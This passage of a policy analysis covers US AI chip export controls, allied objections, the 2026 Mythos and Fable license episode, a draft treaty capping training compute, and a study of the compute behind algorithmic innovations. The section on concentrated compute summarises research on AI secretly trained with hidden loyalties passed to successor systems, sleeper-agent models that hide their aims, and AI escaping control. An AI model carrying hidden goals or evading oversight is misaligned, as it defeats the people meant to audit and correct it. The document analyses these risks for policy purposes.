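The way the government made the rule adds to this concern. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was unprecedented in their experience. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department cited its authority under a 2018 export control law to act without prior notice and comment. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, but must comply in the meantime.

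Supporters can reply that a fixed formula is easier to evade than case-by-case review, and that advance notice would have given Chinese companies months to sign contracts and move chips. Discretion can also help customers, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can approve a Chinese carmaker's rental for crash simulations and refuse a military supplier's, while a flat ban would block both. BIS adopted case-by-case review in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that made H200 sales to China possible.

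That January rule also makes the threshold look oddly strict. BIS has approved hundreds of thousands of chips for China itself, yet a Malaysian company needs permission to rent more than 758 H100s to Chinese customers. The best defense is that the approvals are limited to older models such as the H200, whereas a foreign data center can offer the newest chips. But the threshold is based on TPP, not age, so it also applies to a data center that has only H100s.

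The objection is strongest for services that began before the rule. Two BIS opinions supported the view that renting out compute needed no license, and some companies built data centers on that basis. Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's new statements about the legal status of those earlier arrangements "contestable". Publishing a license policy for existing sites before the February deadline would remove much of the uncertainty without giving evaders useful information. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule came out. Some of that is Chinese demand that the rule was meant to stop, and some may be legal business on hold until BIS clarifies its policy.

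### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a more direct legal basis. The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would amend the 2018 law to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled technology as it regulates exports. Officials could then require a license without first identifying a shipment or a change in a chip's use.

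The act would strengthen the legal basis for the user-based approach. The department could regulate rentals directly, so a court would have less reason to ask whether renting out a chip that stays in its rack counts as transferring it. Depending on how the department used this power, it could also cover Chinese customers of data centers in the United States, whom the November rule leaves out. The act would not help operators find hidden owners. It would settle doubts about officials' authority but also widen their discretion, because they would choose which customers to cover and what thresholds to set.

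The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it didn't become law. The House passed the current bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The bill was not among the three export control measures that the House put into the annual defense bill that December.

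## Objections from the countries placed under limits

Foreign governments objected to American chip limits in January 2025, when the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, and again in November 2026, when BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote access and required licenses for five countries. They complained that the United States treated its allies unequally and held back their economic development, and that they depended on a supplier that could change its terms at any time. The complaint about dependence became much more serious in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two AI models.

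### Allies ranked below other allies

The AI Diffusion Rule put some members of NATO and the European Union in the top tier and capped the others. Barath Harithas of CSIS noted that the top tier left out Poland, Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, although they had strongly supported American security initiatives since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He expected them to feel slighted, "and bitterly so". Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, criticized the decision.

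The European Commission objected on behalf of the whole EU. On the day of the announcement, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioners for technology and trade, issued a joint statement calling the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The Commission also objected that the limits would divide the single market, which lets goods and companies move freely between member countries. A German company could have equipped a data center in Dresden without a license but would have needed one for a site in Wrocław, Poland. A Polish company would have needed a license in either city, and German buyers would have had to promise not to resell their chips in Poland.

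BIS answered that it had judged how well governments prevented diversion, so being an ally was not enough. Harithas calls this an unofficial "secondary filter" and thinks Washington wanted partners whose export controls and enforcement matched its own. He suggests that Switzerland's neutrality and India's history of nonalignment also counted against them. A capped government could double its cap by giving security assurances. India was soon negotiating directly over AI infrastructure, and in February 2025 President Trump and Prime Minister Modi promised a joint plan for building large American AI installations in India.

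The answer is reasonable in principle, but BIS didn't publish an assessment of each country, so Polish officials couldn't tell which test they had failed. Poland and Germany apply the same EU regulation to exports of sensitive technology, so any relevant difference had to be in how well they enforced it. The allies largely won this argument, since the Trump administration later cited the harm to relations with second-tier countries as a reason for dropping the rule.

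The November 2026 rule raised the issue of equal treatment again, this time between companies. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes the result in Singapore as a two-tier system that favors American cloud companies over local ones. Two Singaporean ministries said in a joint statement that they were exploring "trusted access for Singapore companies" with US authorities. They added that they did not condone companies using Singapore to get around other countries' export controls.

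American officials can point to Megaspeed, the Singapore company they suspect of passing chips to China. Its regional subsidiaries allegedly supplied Chinese firms with over $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026). Indonesian officials who searched one subsidiary found server racks with the processors missing. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

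Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially over Super Micro, an American server supplier. If that is true, some of the enforcement problem lies in the United States, and an exemption for American companies doesn't address it.

### Lost development

Several governments subject to the caps had built their economic plans around data centers. CSIS expected the AI Diffusion Rule to do the most harm to Malaysia, where Nvidia had a $4.3 billion partnership with the conglomerate YTL. It also named India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose AI ambitions depended on more compute.

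Defenders of the rule replied that it would affect only a handful of countries. More than three-quarters of the world's AI data center capacity was already in the United States and the other top-tier countries, and few capped states were serious competitors in AI. Most of them, on this view, had no plans that would use up their full allowance. Simple arithmetic supports this. With about 120 capped countries, the basic caps added up to

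120 × 49,900 ≈ 6.0 million H100s.

All the AI compute outside the United States and China, including France's and Japan's, is about 18 percent of the world total, or roughly 3.1 million H100-equivalents. The caps together allowed about twice that, and most capped countries would have stayed far below their limits. Even one country's cap of 49,900 H100s allowed about six times the computing power of the roughly 25,000 older Nvidia A100 chips that OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

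The reply is much less convincing for countries with large projects. In February 2025 the European Commission announced plans for "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If those were B200s, one site would need 3.6 billion TPP, more than four times what the basic cap allowed Poland over three years. An approved company's quota would have covered the site by the end of 2026, but the Commission would have needed American approval for a public project in Europe. India's national AI program had about 38,000 chips in its shared pool in 2025, which was below the cap, but private orders in India would have counted toward the same limit.

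Harithas also thought the reply misjudged how people would react. He wrote that telling a country it was never going to win is very different from telling it "you are not allowed to try". He expected resentment even in places that would never reach the cap. The rule would have helped some countries in the Middle East and Central Asia, though. Their buyers already needed a license for every advanced chip, and the rule would have exempted small orders.

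#### Malaysia and Brazil in November 2026

The November 2026 rule doesn't cap anyone, so the complaint about development now concerns delays, refusals and lost customers. Malaysia has the most at stake, with nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he also wanted the United States to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties.

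Two weeks later Johari told parliament that his officials were struggling to enforce the American rules because they didn't know who was importing the chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he asked the United States for the names. The United States is asking governments to stop evasion, but it holds some of the information they need. Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship American AI chips since July 2025, but smugglers won't apply for one, and the permits don't give officials a list of the chips that stay in the country.

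Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer line on Chinese investment. On December 1 he told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not agree to bar companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he said the American condition required American companies to export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. The November rule covers who receives and uses AI chips and contains no such requirement, so he was probably describing wider trade talks. Anwar said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries, and mentioned a $15 billion Google project.

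Brazil's government said less at first and was still assessing the effects on November 17, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). In *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, Queiroz (2026) warned that the rule could affect the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer and the private data centers that Brazil encourages through its Redata program, but stressed that the rule was a licensing requirement, not an embargo.

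In Brazil the rule also became part of a larger quarrel with the United States. *Batalha dos chips e guerra comercial reacendem briga Lula-Trump* (Galão, 2026) lists it alongside a dispute over American tariffs at the World Trade Organization and President Trump's demand that the Philippines stop importing Brazilian food. BIS gave diversion as its reason for the rule, and these events don't prove another motive. But a Brazilian official has good reason to wonder whether a chip license will depend on a tariff dispute, especially after the United Arab Emirates got better terms partly for its help in a war.

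Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, was the most accommodating. She said her government was "prepared" for the rule, didn't want the country to become a transshipment hub, and would look more closely at data centers. Such cooperation does a government little harm if BIS approves honest buyers quickly. Nobody could yet know in early December whether BIS would do so, because the rule was less than three weeks old.

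### The letter on Mythos and Fable

A government can complain about dependence without showing that any particular limit is unfair. Harithas pointed out that American export controls had grown by more than 500 pages in 30 months. Countries that had accepted the controls when they were aimed at China might reconsider after seeing that the same powers could be used against them. In 2026 the United States applied those powers to a finished product by restricting who could use two of Anthropic's models.

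On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The government uses this kind of order, called an "is-informed letter", to notify one company privately that it needs a license, without issuing a public rule. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign from American users on short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

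Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Press reports said an American company had warned officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks.

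The government lifted its restrictions in two steps. On June 26, it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the recipients as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 remained under the original order. In a letter dated June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. The episode lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

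Mayer Brown notes that the department treated access to a model over a network as an export, contrary to its earlier advice on cloud computing. One of the two provisions the department cited deals with military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, yet the license requirement also covered people in Canada and Japan. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

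#### What the episode means for countries that rent AI

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, University of Surrey researchers Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Fable without warning or any contractual remedy. They conclude that a country without its own frontier developer has access only as a privilege, which the producing state can withdraw within days. A country's tier would have made no difference, since a bank in Paris lost access just as a bank in Warsaw did.

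This weakens an argument for keeping compute among close allies. Supporters of the AI Diffusion Rule had said that a country like Thailand could gain more from using AI than from hosting data centers. Relying on data centers abroad makes sense only if foreign customers can count on continued access. Having their own data centers wouldn't have solved the problem in June either, because Anthropic held Fable's weights. A government with 50,000 H100s could have kept running other models, but not Fable.

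American officials can reply that they faced an unusual security risk, negotiated quickly and lifted the order in less than three weeks. But Kessler's testimony, reported in S&P Global (2026), would not reassure a foreign government. He said such letters don't require the review by other departments that license applications receive, and warned that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any developer that skipped the administration's voluntary process for new releases. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies.

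The next order could be easier to keep in place. American customers also lost access to the models in June, which gave the government a domestic reason to settle. If developers learn to separate users by nationality, a future order could cut off foreigners without Americans noticing.

A single 18-day episode is still limited evidence of harm. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves call the exposure "prospective rather than immediate", because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. Customers could also switch to another developer, though not always to its newest product. On June 26 a second American developer released new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

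### The "Third Way"

Most observers in early 2025 assumed that capped countries would either try to join the top tier or move closer to China. Harithas described a "Third Way", in which a group of capped states might build their own mid-level AI supply, good enough to give them some independence without competing at the frontier. He thought this gradual drift was a greater risk to the United States than open defiance.

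Harithas also expected these states to favor open models, partly because the rule's control on model weights exempted published ones. A developer in India could therefore have avoided American licensing by publishing its model's weights. China publishes more open models than any other country, so he expected it to become the leading alternative supplier.

Later events show how governments act when they worry about depending on the United States, but not how countries would have responded to the caps or the control on weights, because BIS never enforced either.

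Governments have bought and planned more computing power, but their programs depend heavily on American chips. In addition to India's pool and the European gigafactories, Brazil plans a supercomputer in the state of Rio Grande do Norte, which President Lula announced in August 2026 along with a new phase of the national AI plan (Sputnik Brasil, *Lula anuncia supercomputador no RN e nova fase do plano brasileiro*, 2026). A government that owns a machine can decide who uses it and keep it running during a dispute, but it still needs the United States to approve or at least tolerate the next purchase, as Brazil found within three months of the announcement.

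Almost none of these countries can keep up with the AI frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, and that the cost of staying at the frontier grows two to three and a half times every year. At that rate, a budget that just covers a frontier model today would pay for between an eighth and a forty-third of one in three years. Woodward and Rogoyski think governments can realistically control how and where they run models and which data they use, but can't expect to train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

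Harithas's prediction about open models has proved more accurate. In September 2025 Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a language model with published weights and training data. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research program, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's open model Qwen, after basing earlier versions on models from Meta and Google. The American control on weights can't explain these choices, because BIS never enforced it. Open models are free, and a government can keep running a copy whatever the developer or its home country later decides.

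Open models are also fairly capable. In July 2026 British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. For a government that lost access to Fable, a model like this would be a weaker but usable substitute for many tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that relying on open models carries more political risk than people assume. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, but a country that relies on Chinese models would still depend on a foreign supplier for new versions.

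The capped states have not formed a bloc. Poland and the three Baltic states proposed a shared AI gigafactory in 2025, the kind of cooperation Harithas had in mind, but did so inside a European program that also includes France and Germany. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, the capped states with the most money, made separate deals with Washington. The five countries in the November 2026 rule also responded separately, although four of them belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, whose leaders had just met in Manila. Anwar used that meeting to present Malaysia's position to Trump, while Singapore sought access for Singaporean companies.

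Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a mixture closer to what governments are doing: negotiated guarantees of access, local machines for running models, open models as a backup, shared regional computing, investment in skilled people and better basic cybersecurity. A government can start on most of this without American permission. A guarantee of access, however, requires American agreement, and even the terms that the United Arab Emirates negotiated are partly temporary.

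## The case that concentrated compute is itself a danger

Keeping most of the world's compute in the United States and a few allied countries makes it harder for China to catch up, but it also puts a very powerful resource within reach of a small number of people. Some researchers worry that this replaces one strategic risk with another. A group inside the leading country could use AI to escape the usual limits on its power, and the country itself could use its compute to coerce other countries.

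### How a small group could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how a head of state, a military official or the chief executive of an AI company could use AI that outperforms human experts to take over a country. They think this could happen even in an established democracy.

Coups are hard today because nobody can carry one out alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse an order or tell the press. AI that could do these people's jobs would remove that check. A president could insist that military robots obey presidential orders, with no clear rule for orders that break the law. An executive could secretly train a company's AI to serve the executive's interests, and that AI could pass the hidden loyalty on to any successors it designed. A few people could also keep the most capable AI to themselves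 and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

Compute determines how much AI labor such a group would command. Davidson and colleagues start from Epoch AI's projection that the largest AI company will have about 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030, nearly six times the world total that Stanford HAI counted. At 40 percent of peak speed, those chips would perform roughly 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between

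10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion

copies of a human-level worker. The range is enormous because nobody knows how much computation a brain does, but even the low figure is a large workforce to put under one person's control.

The same researchers expect the number of frontier developers to shrink because frontier development costs grow about 2.5-fold a year, AI that does AI research could let the leader extend its lead, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security. They acknowledge some evidence against this, since the most expensive models came from four organizations between 2000 and 2020 and from more than twenty afterward.

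The argument is about who controls AI development, and a retention rule doesn't reduce the number of developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would still compete if all their chips were in Texas. But they would all be under one government, and if it merged their work into a national project, there might be no comparable project in a friendly country to check the results. Davidson and colleagues recommend avoiding a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. They suggest spreading authority partly by supporting frontier development and the compute supply chain in several countries. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed this in top-tier allied countries but not in most others.

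This reasoning concerns AI well beyond what existed when it was written, but the part about hidden loyalties has some experimental support. Researchers have built simple "sleeper agent" models that hide their aims until they can act on them. In another experiment, auditors with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Outside auditors may therefore need much more access than developers usually give them.

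### What a host can do to its customers

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare compute to oil in discussing power between states. They expect a country that relies on foreign compute to be exposed. The host could cut or slow that country's access in a crisis, when the country's military needs AI most. Suppliers could raise prices or reserve scarce capacity for other users.

An AI importer is worse off than an oil importer in one respect, because many countries store months of oil but nobody can stockpile an AI service. Replacing a lost supplier would also be difficult, since all the countries outside the United States and China together have less than a fifth of the world's AI compute, and American companies own some of that.

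In other respects the comparison exaggerates the host's power. A cutoff doesn't disable the chips and open models that a country already has, and threatening one costs the host money and encourages customers to look for other suppliers.

Moving data centers abroad would remove only part of the danger. The United States can still cut off foreign customers through its developers, as it did with Mythos and Fable in June 2026, and it can withhold new chips.

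### Why supporters still prefer democratic hosts

Supporters of a democratic lead reply that compute has to be somewhere, and that democracies have courts, elections, a free press and competing companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues at Carnegie argue that authoritarian rulers have historically had to make concessions to skilled workers and worry about their own armies, and that AI could free them from both constraints. Davidson and colleagues worry about the same mechanism, but here it applies to governments that already have fewer checks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also expect more accidents under such governments. They cite Chernobyl and the destruction of the Aral Sea, where officials suppressed dissent and were reluctant to report bad news.

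Dispersing chips can therefore make things worse, depending on who receives them. Data centers in Poland or India would put more compute under elected governments. But the Emirati deal sends far more compute to a monarchy, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that Gulf governments want to use AI for surveillance and social control.

Davidson and colleagues rely on many of the same democratic institutions. They want legislators from all major parties to see what the leading models can do, courts and independent auditors to have a role, and militaries to buy AI from several suppliers. They worry that these institutions can't check what they don't know about. In April 2025, no rule required developers to publicly disclose the abilities of models they used only internally.

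They also accept that wide access has its own dangers, since terrorists shouldn't have a model that can design weapons. For the most dangerous abilities, they recommend oversight by several trusted bodies, so that neither one person nor everyone has control. A country can set up this oversight while keeping all its compute at home. The coup argument is therefore stronger against a single national AI project than against a geographic limit on chips. The coercion argument applies more directly to geographic limits, because a country's courts and elections do little to protect foreign customers.

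### A ceiling that binds the leaders too

Another group of researchers, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks no country should be racing ahead, democratic or not. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafts a treaty to halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI everywhere, possibly for decades. They fear that AI much smarter than humans would escape control and cause human extinction, whoever built it, so an American lead would offer no protection.

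The main limit in their draft is on the total number of operations used to train a model.

| Training run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free of oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule treated a model as sensitive. It would have outlawed DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 existing models were already above this threshold in mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much. The drafters chose a low ceiling because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Supervisors could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving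 cars.

#### Registering and watching the chips

Governments would have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a single 72-chip Nvidia rack would be over the limit. By comparison, the American remote-access rule of November 2026 applies above about 758 H100s.

The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so at half of peak speed 16 of them perform

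16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

Someone with an unregistered cluster would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so they could train a small model but would find it impractical to train a banned one.

Owners would keep their chips, and large data centers could stay in place. Smaller clusters might have to move to a monitored site, where their owners could use them remotely. Officials would track new chips from the factory onward. Countries outside the treaty would normally be refused chips, so export controls would continue, but a country could escape them by joining.

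Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of an operator's declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also slow the network connections between chips enough to prevent large-scale training while still allowing finished models to run. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to turn the chips off.

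#### The ban on research

A fixed ceiling would weaken as developers learned to use compute more efficiently. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²⁴ operations would match a run of 10²⁶ today, since 3⁴·² ≈ 100.

The draft therefore also bans research into much better training methods for general-purpose AI and into more efficient AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, monitor where they work and protect whistleblowers. These measures go much further than any chip cap so far. The drafters say they dislike restricting research but see no other way to keep the ceiling effective.

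### Two governments in charge

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, initially as its only members. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto a decision by the treaty's technical staff. A developer planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Other countries could join the treaty and propose changes, but amendments would need only the Council's consent.

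This would prevent either leader from training the superhuman AI that a small group might use to seize power, but control would still be concentrated. A Brazilian developer who now worries about decisions in Washington would also have to worry about decisions in Beijing. The drafters defend the arrangement on the grounds that it reflects who has power over AI today, and say the Council could expand.

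The Council's voting rule also weakens inspections. Any country could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but the Council would have to approve it unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The draft compensates by letting both countries use their own intelligence agencies to verify compliance, and by forbidding interference with satellites and similar means of monitoring. It also authorizes sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against violators, which would be extremely dangerous between two nuclear powers.

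### Whether the treaty could work

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist. The United States would give up its lead, companies would lose investments, and everyone would forgo some benefits of better AI. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as secure communication between officials and advance notice of large training runs. They point out that countries have agreed before to limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the major naval powers scrap dozens of warships. But battleships are much easier to count than training runs, and for much of 2026 the American and Chinese governments couldn't agree on how many H200s China should have.

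Finding the chips would be a serious problem too. The drafters think intelligence agencies could find clusters of 10,000 H100s fairly easily, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult to find. Sixteen H100s use only about 11 kilowatts, far too little to stand out in satellite imagery. The draft gives governments 120 days to register every covered cluster, but its appendix allows two years for the smallest ones.

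A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a banned training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. That would break the treaty, but the resulting model would not be extraordinary by 2025 standards. The same cluster would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Small secret clusters are therefore a limited danger unless secret research makes training much more efficient.

Large registered data centers could be more dangerous if a government expelled the inspectors. A site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours and 10²⁶ in about 12 days. A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its covered clusters, but North Korea left the nuclear nonproliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. Destroying the world's AI chips would give other countries far more time to respond, but the drafters rejected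 that option because it would also end the chips' useful work.

The proposal is also dated. Its drafters designed the monitoring mainly to detect training, because they judged that the models of August 2025 couldn't do much to advance AI research themselves. Models have improved greatly since then. The drafters warned that once AI could do a substantial part of AI development, a treaty would have to control what models were used for as well as how they were trained. That would require much more intrusive inspections.

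Critics also object that a worldwide system for monitoring chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues agree, but answer that privately controlled superintelligence might leave power with one to ten people, which they consider far worse. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near has much less reason to accept the risks of such monitoring.

### Preserving a lead or stopping everyone

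A country cap and the draft treaty both restrict chips, but they address different dangers.

| Strategic risk | Caps that preserve a lead | A ceiling on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| A rival overtakes | The main target | Stops both sides from advancing, but ends the American lead |
| Diversion or theft | Leaves fewer chips abroad to divert | Tracks nearly all chips, but stolen models still run |
| Misuse by more actors | Limits who can build advanced models | Stops models from becoming more dangerous, but leaves existing ones in use |
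| Unsafe race or war | Helps only if the leader uses its lead to be careful | Ends the race if both sides comply, but permits force if they don't |
| Too much power in few hands | Can make it worse | Prevents control through superintelligence, but gives two governments authority over the rest |

The treaty covers more of these risks in theory, but it depends on cooperation that doesn't exist, while the United States can impose a cap by itself.

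The two approaches overlap in the short term. The steps Scher and colleagues want governments to take now include tracking chips and keeping advanced chip production in a small group of countries, because an agreement would be harder to verify if production spread. Chip restrictions could therefore prepare for a treaty, but they could also make one less likely if China concluded that the United States wanted inspections only to protect its lead.

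## Does less compute hold back a rival's AI?

Caps that preserve a lead and a treaty that stops everyone both depend on the assumption that a developer with fewer chips will build less capable AI. Scaling laws generally support this assumption. But China has only about 10 percent of the world's AI compute, and its best public models are a few months behind the American ones. Both supporters and opponents of chip limits cite this small gap.

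### What a developer does with its chips

Training large models is the most visible use of chips. A training run that takes 50,000 H100s two months would take 10,000 of them ten months. A developer that loses four-fifths of its chips has to wait five times as long or train a smaller model.

Researchers also use chips to test ideas, usually on small models, before they commit to a large training run. Most of these experiments fail. A developer short of chips can run fewer of them, so it may miss a good idea or discover too late that a bad one doesn't work.

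A finished model needs chips to serve its users. A shortage of these chips may not lower the quality of the best model, but it may limit how many companies, scientists or soldiers can use it. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so it could run about seven times as many copies of an equally good model. Benchmarks usually test one copy at a time, so they don't measure this difference.

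Serving users and improving a model also overlap more than they used to. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that developers can improve results without a larger training run by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A rule that counts only training operations misses this, but a limit on chips still affects it because longer reasoning takes more computing power for every question.

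Finally, scarce compute might slow the discovery of better methods, which cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. A rival that can keep finding better methods with few chips can make up for part of the shortage, but otherwise the effect of a chip limit will grow over time.

### The study of 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute researchers need to discover better methods. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft treaty.

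The study began with two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had described their training in detail, and the three earlier models that led to them. Barnett listed 36 innovations that the developers had used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They include new model designs, ways of preparing data and ways of splitting work among chips.

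For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments, counting every model the researchers trained, including those built only for comparison. He also recorded the combined speed of their hardware. Some figures came from the researchers, and some papers gave too little information for an estimate. A few examples show the range, with hardware speed expressed in H100 equivalents.

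| Innovation | Year | Operations in the experiments | Hardware, in H100s (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the basic design of most language models | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's training data structures among chips | 2019 | negligible | 51 |
| PTD-P, which combines several ways of splitting up training | 2021 | negligible | 484 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the transformer | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 |
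| Multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek design that saves memory | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | no figure |

Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Many of these methods produce the same mathematical result more efficiently, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. A short test may still need hundreds of chips.

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps. About half used no more than the roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. About half would also have been possible with eight H100s. He thinks these counts overstate the effect of a cap, because researchers with less compute would use it more carefully or run their machines for longer.

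Both caps are much stricter than any government's current rules. The fastest hardware in the catalog was equivalent to about 484 H100s, and the most demanding set of experiments took 3.85 × 10²³ operations. A data center can rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese customers without a license, and that many chips running at 40 percent of peak speed could finish those experiments in about 15 days.

Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress". He drew the same conclusion about American export controls, because rival states probably already have enough hardware for algorithmic research. He left open the possibility that governments could slow this progress, and suggested combining caps with other legal measures.

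#### What the catalog leaves out

Newer innovations would have fared much worse under the caps than older ones. All eight entries from 2024 used more operations than GPT-2's training. Across the catalog, the operations used per innovation, excluding negligible cases, grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware speed grew about 2.1-fold. Computing power per dollar grew only 1.3-fold a year. If these trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations, and Barnett thinks caps at that level could slow progress.

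The result for hardware is less certain than the result for operations, because only 23 of the 36 entries have a hardware figure. Ten of the twelve innovations that used more than 10²² operations lack one, so the cap of eight H100s was tested mostly against innovations that used fewer operations.

The biggest omission is failed experiments, which researchers rarely publish. Barnett therefore treats his figures as a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, though not on the compute they needed. He also counted only the work that introduced each idea, not later tests at larger scale. The catalog excludes the unpublished methods of closed developers and everything after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

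Failed experiments matter because a chip limit mainly reduces the number of attempts. A developer with 10,000 H100s for research, running at 40 percent of peak speed, could repeat the experiments behind multi-head latent attention about 800 times a year. With 2,000 H100s, it could repeat them about 160 times, which is still plenty to make that particular discovery. But if only one attempt in 50 produces a useful new method, the developer would find 16 a year with 10,000 chips and about three with 2,000.

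The study is therefore good evidence that today's limits can't keep a rival from making any particular discovery of this kind, but weaker evidence about how many it will make. A rival can also use discoveries made elsewhere. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett cataloged for DeepSeek-V3. It could read about the other 12 without paying for the original experiments.

### Developers who expect to slow down

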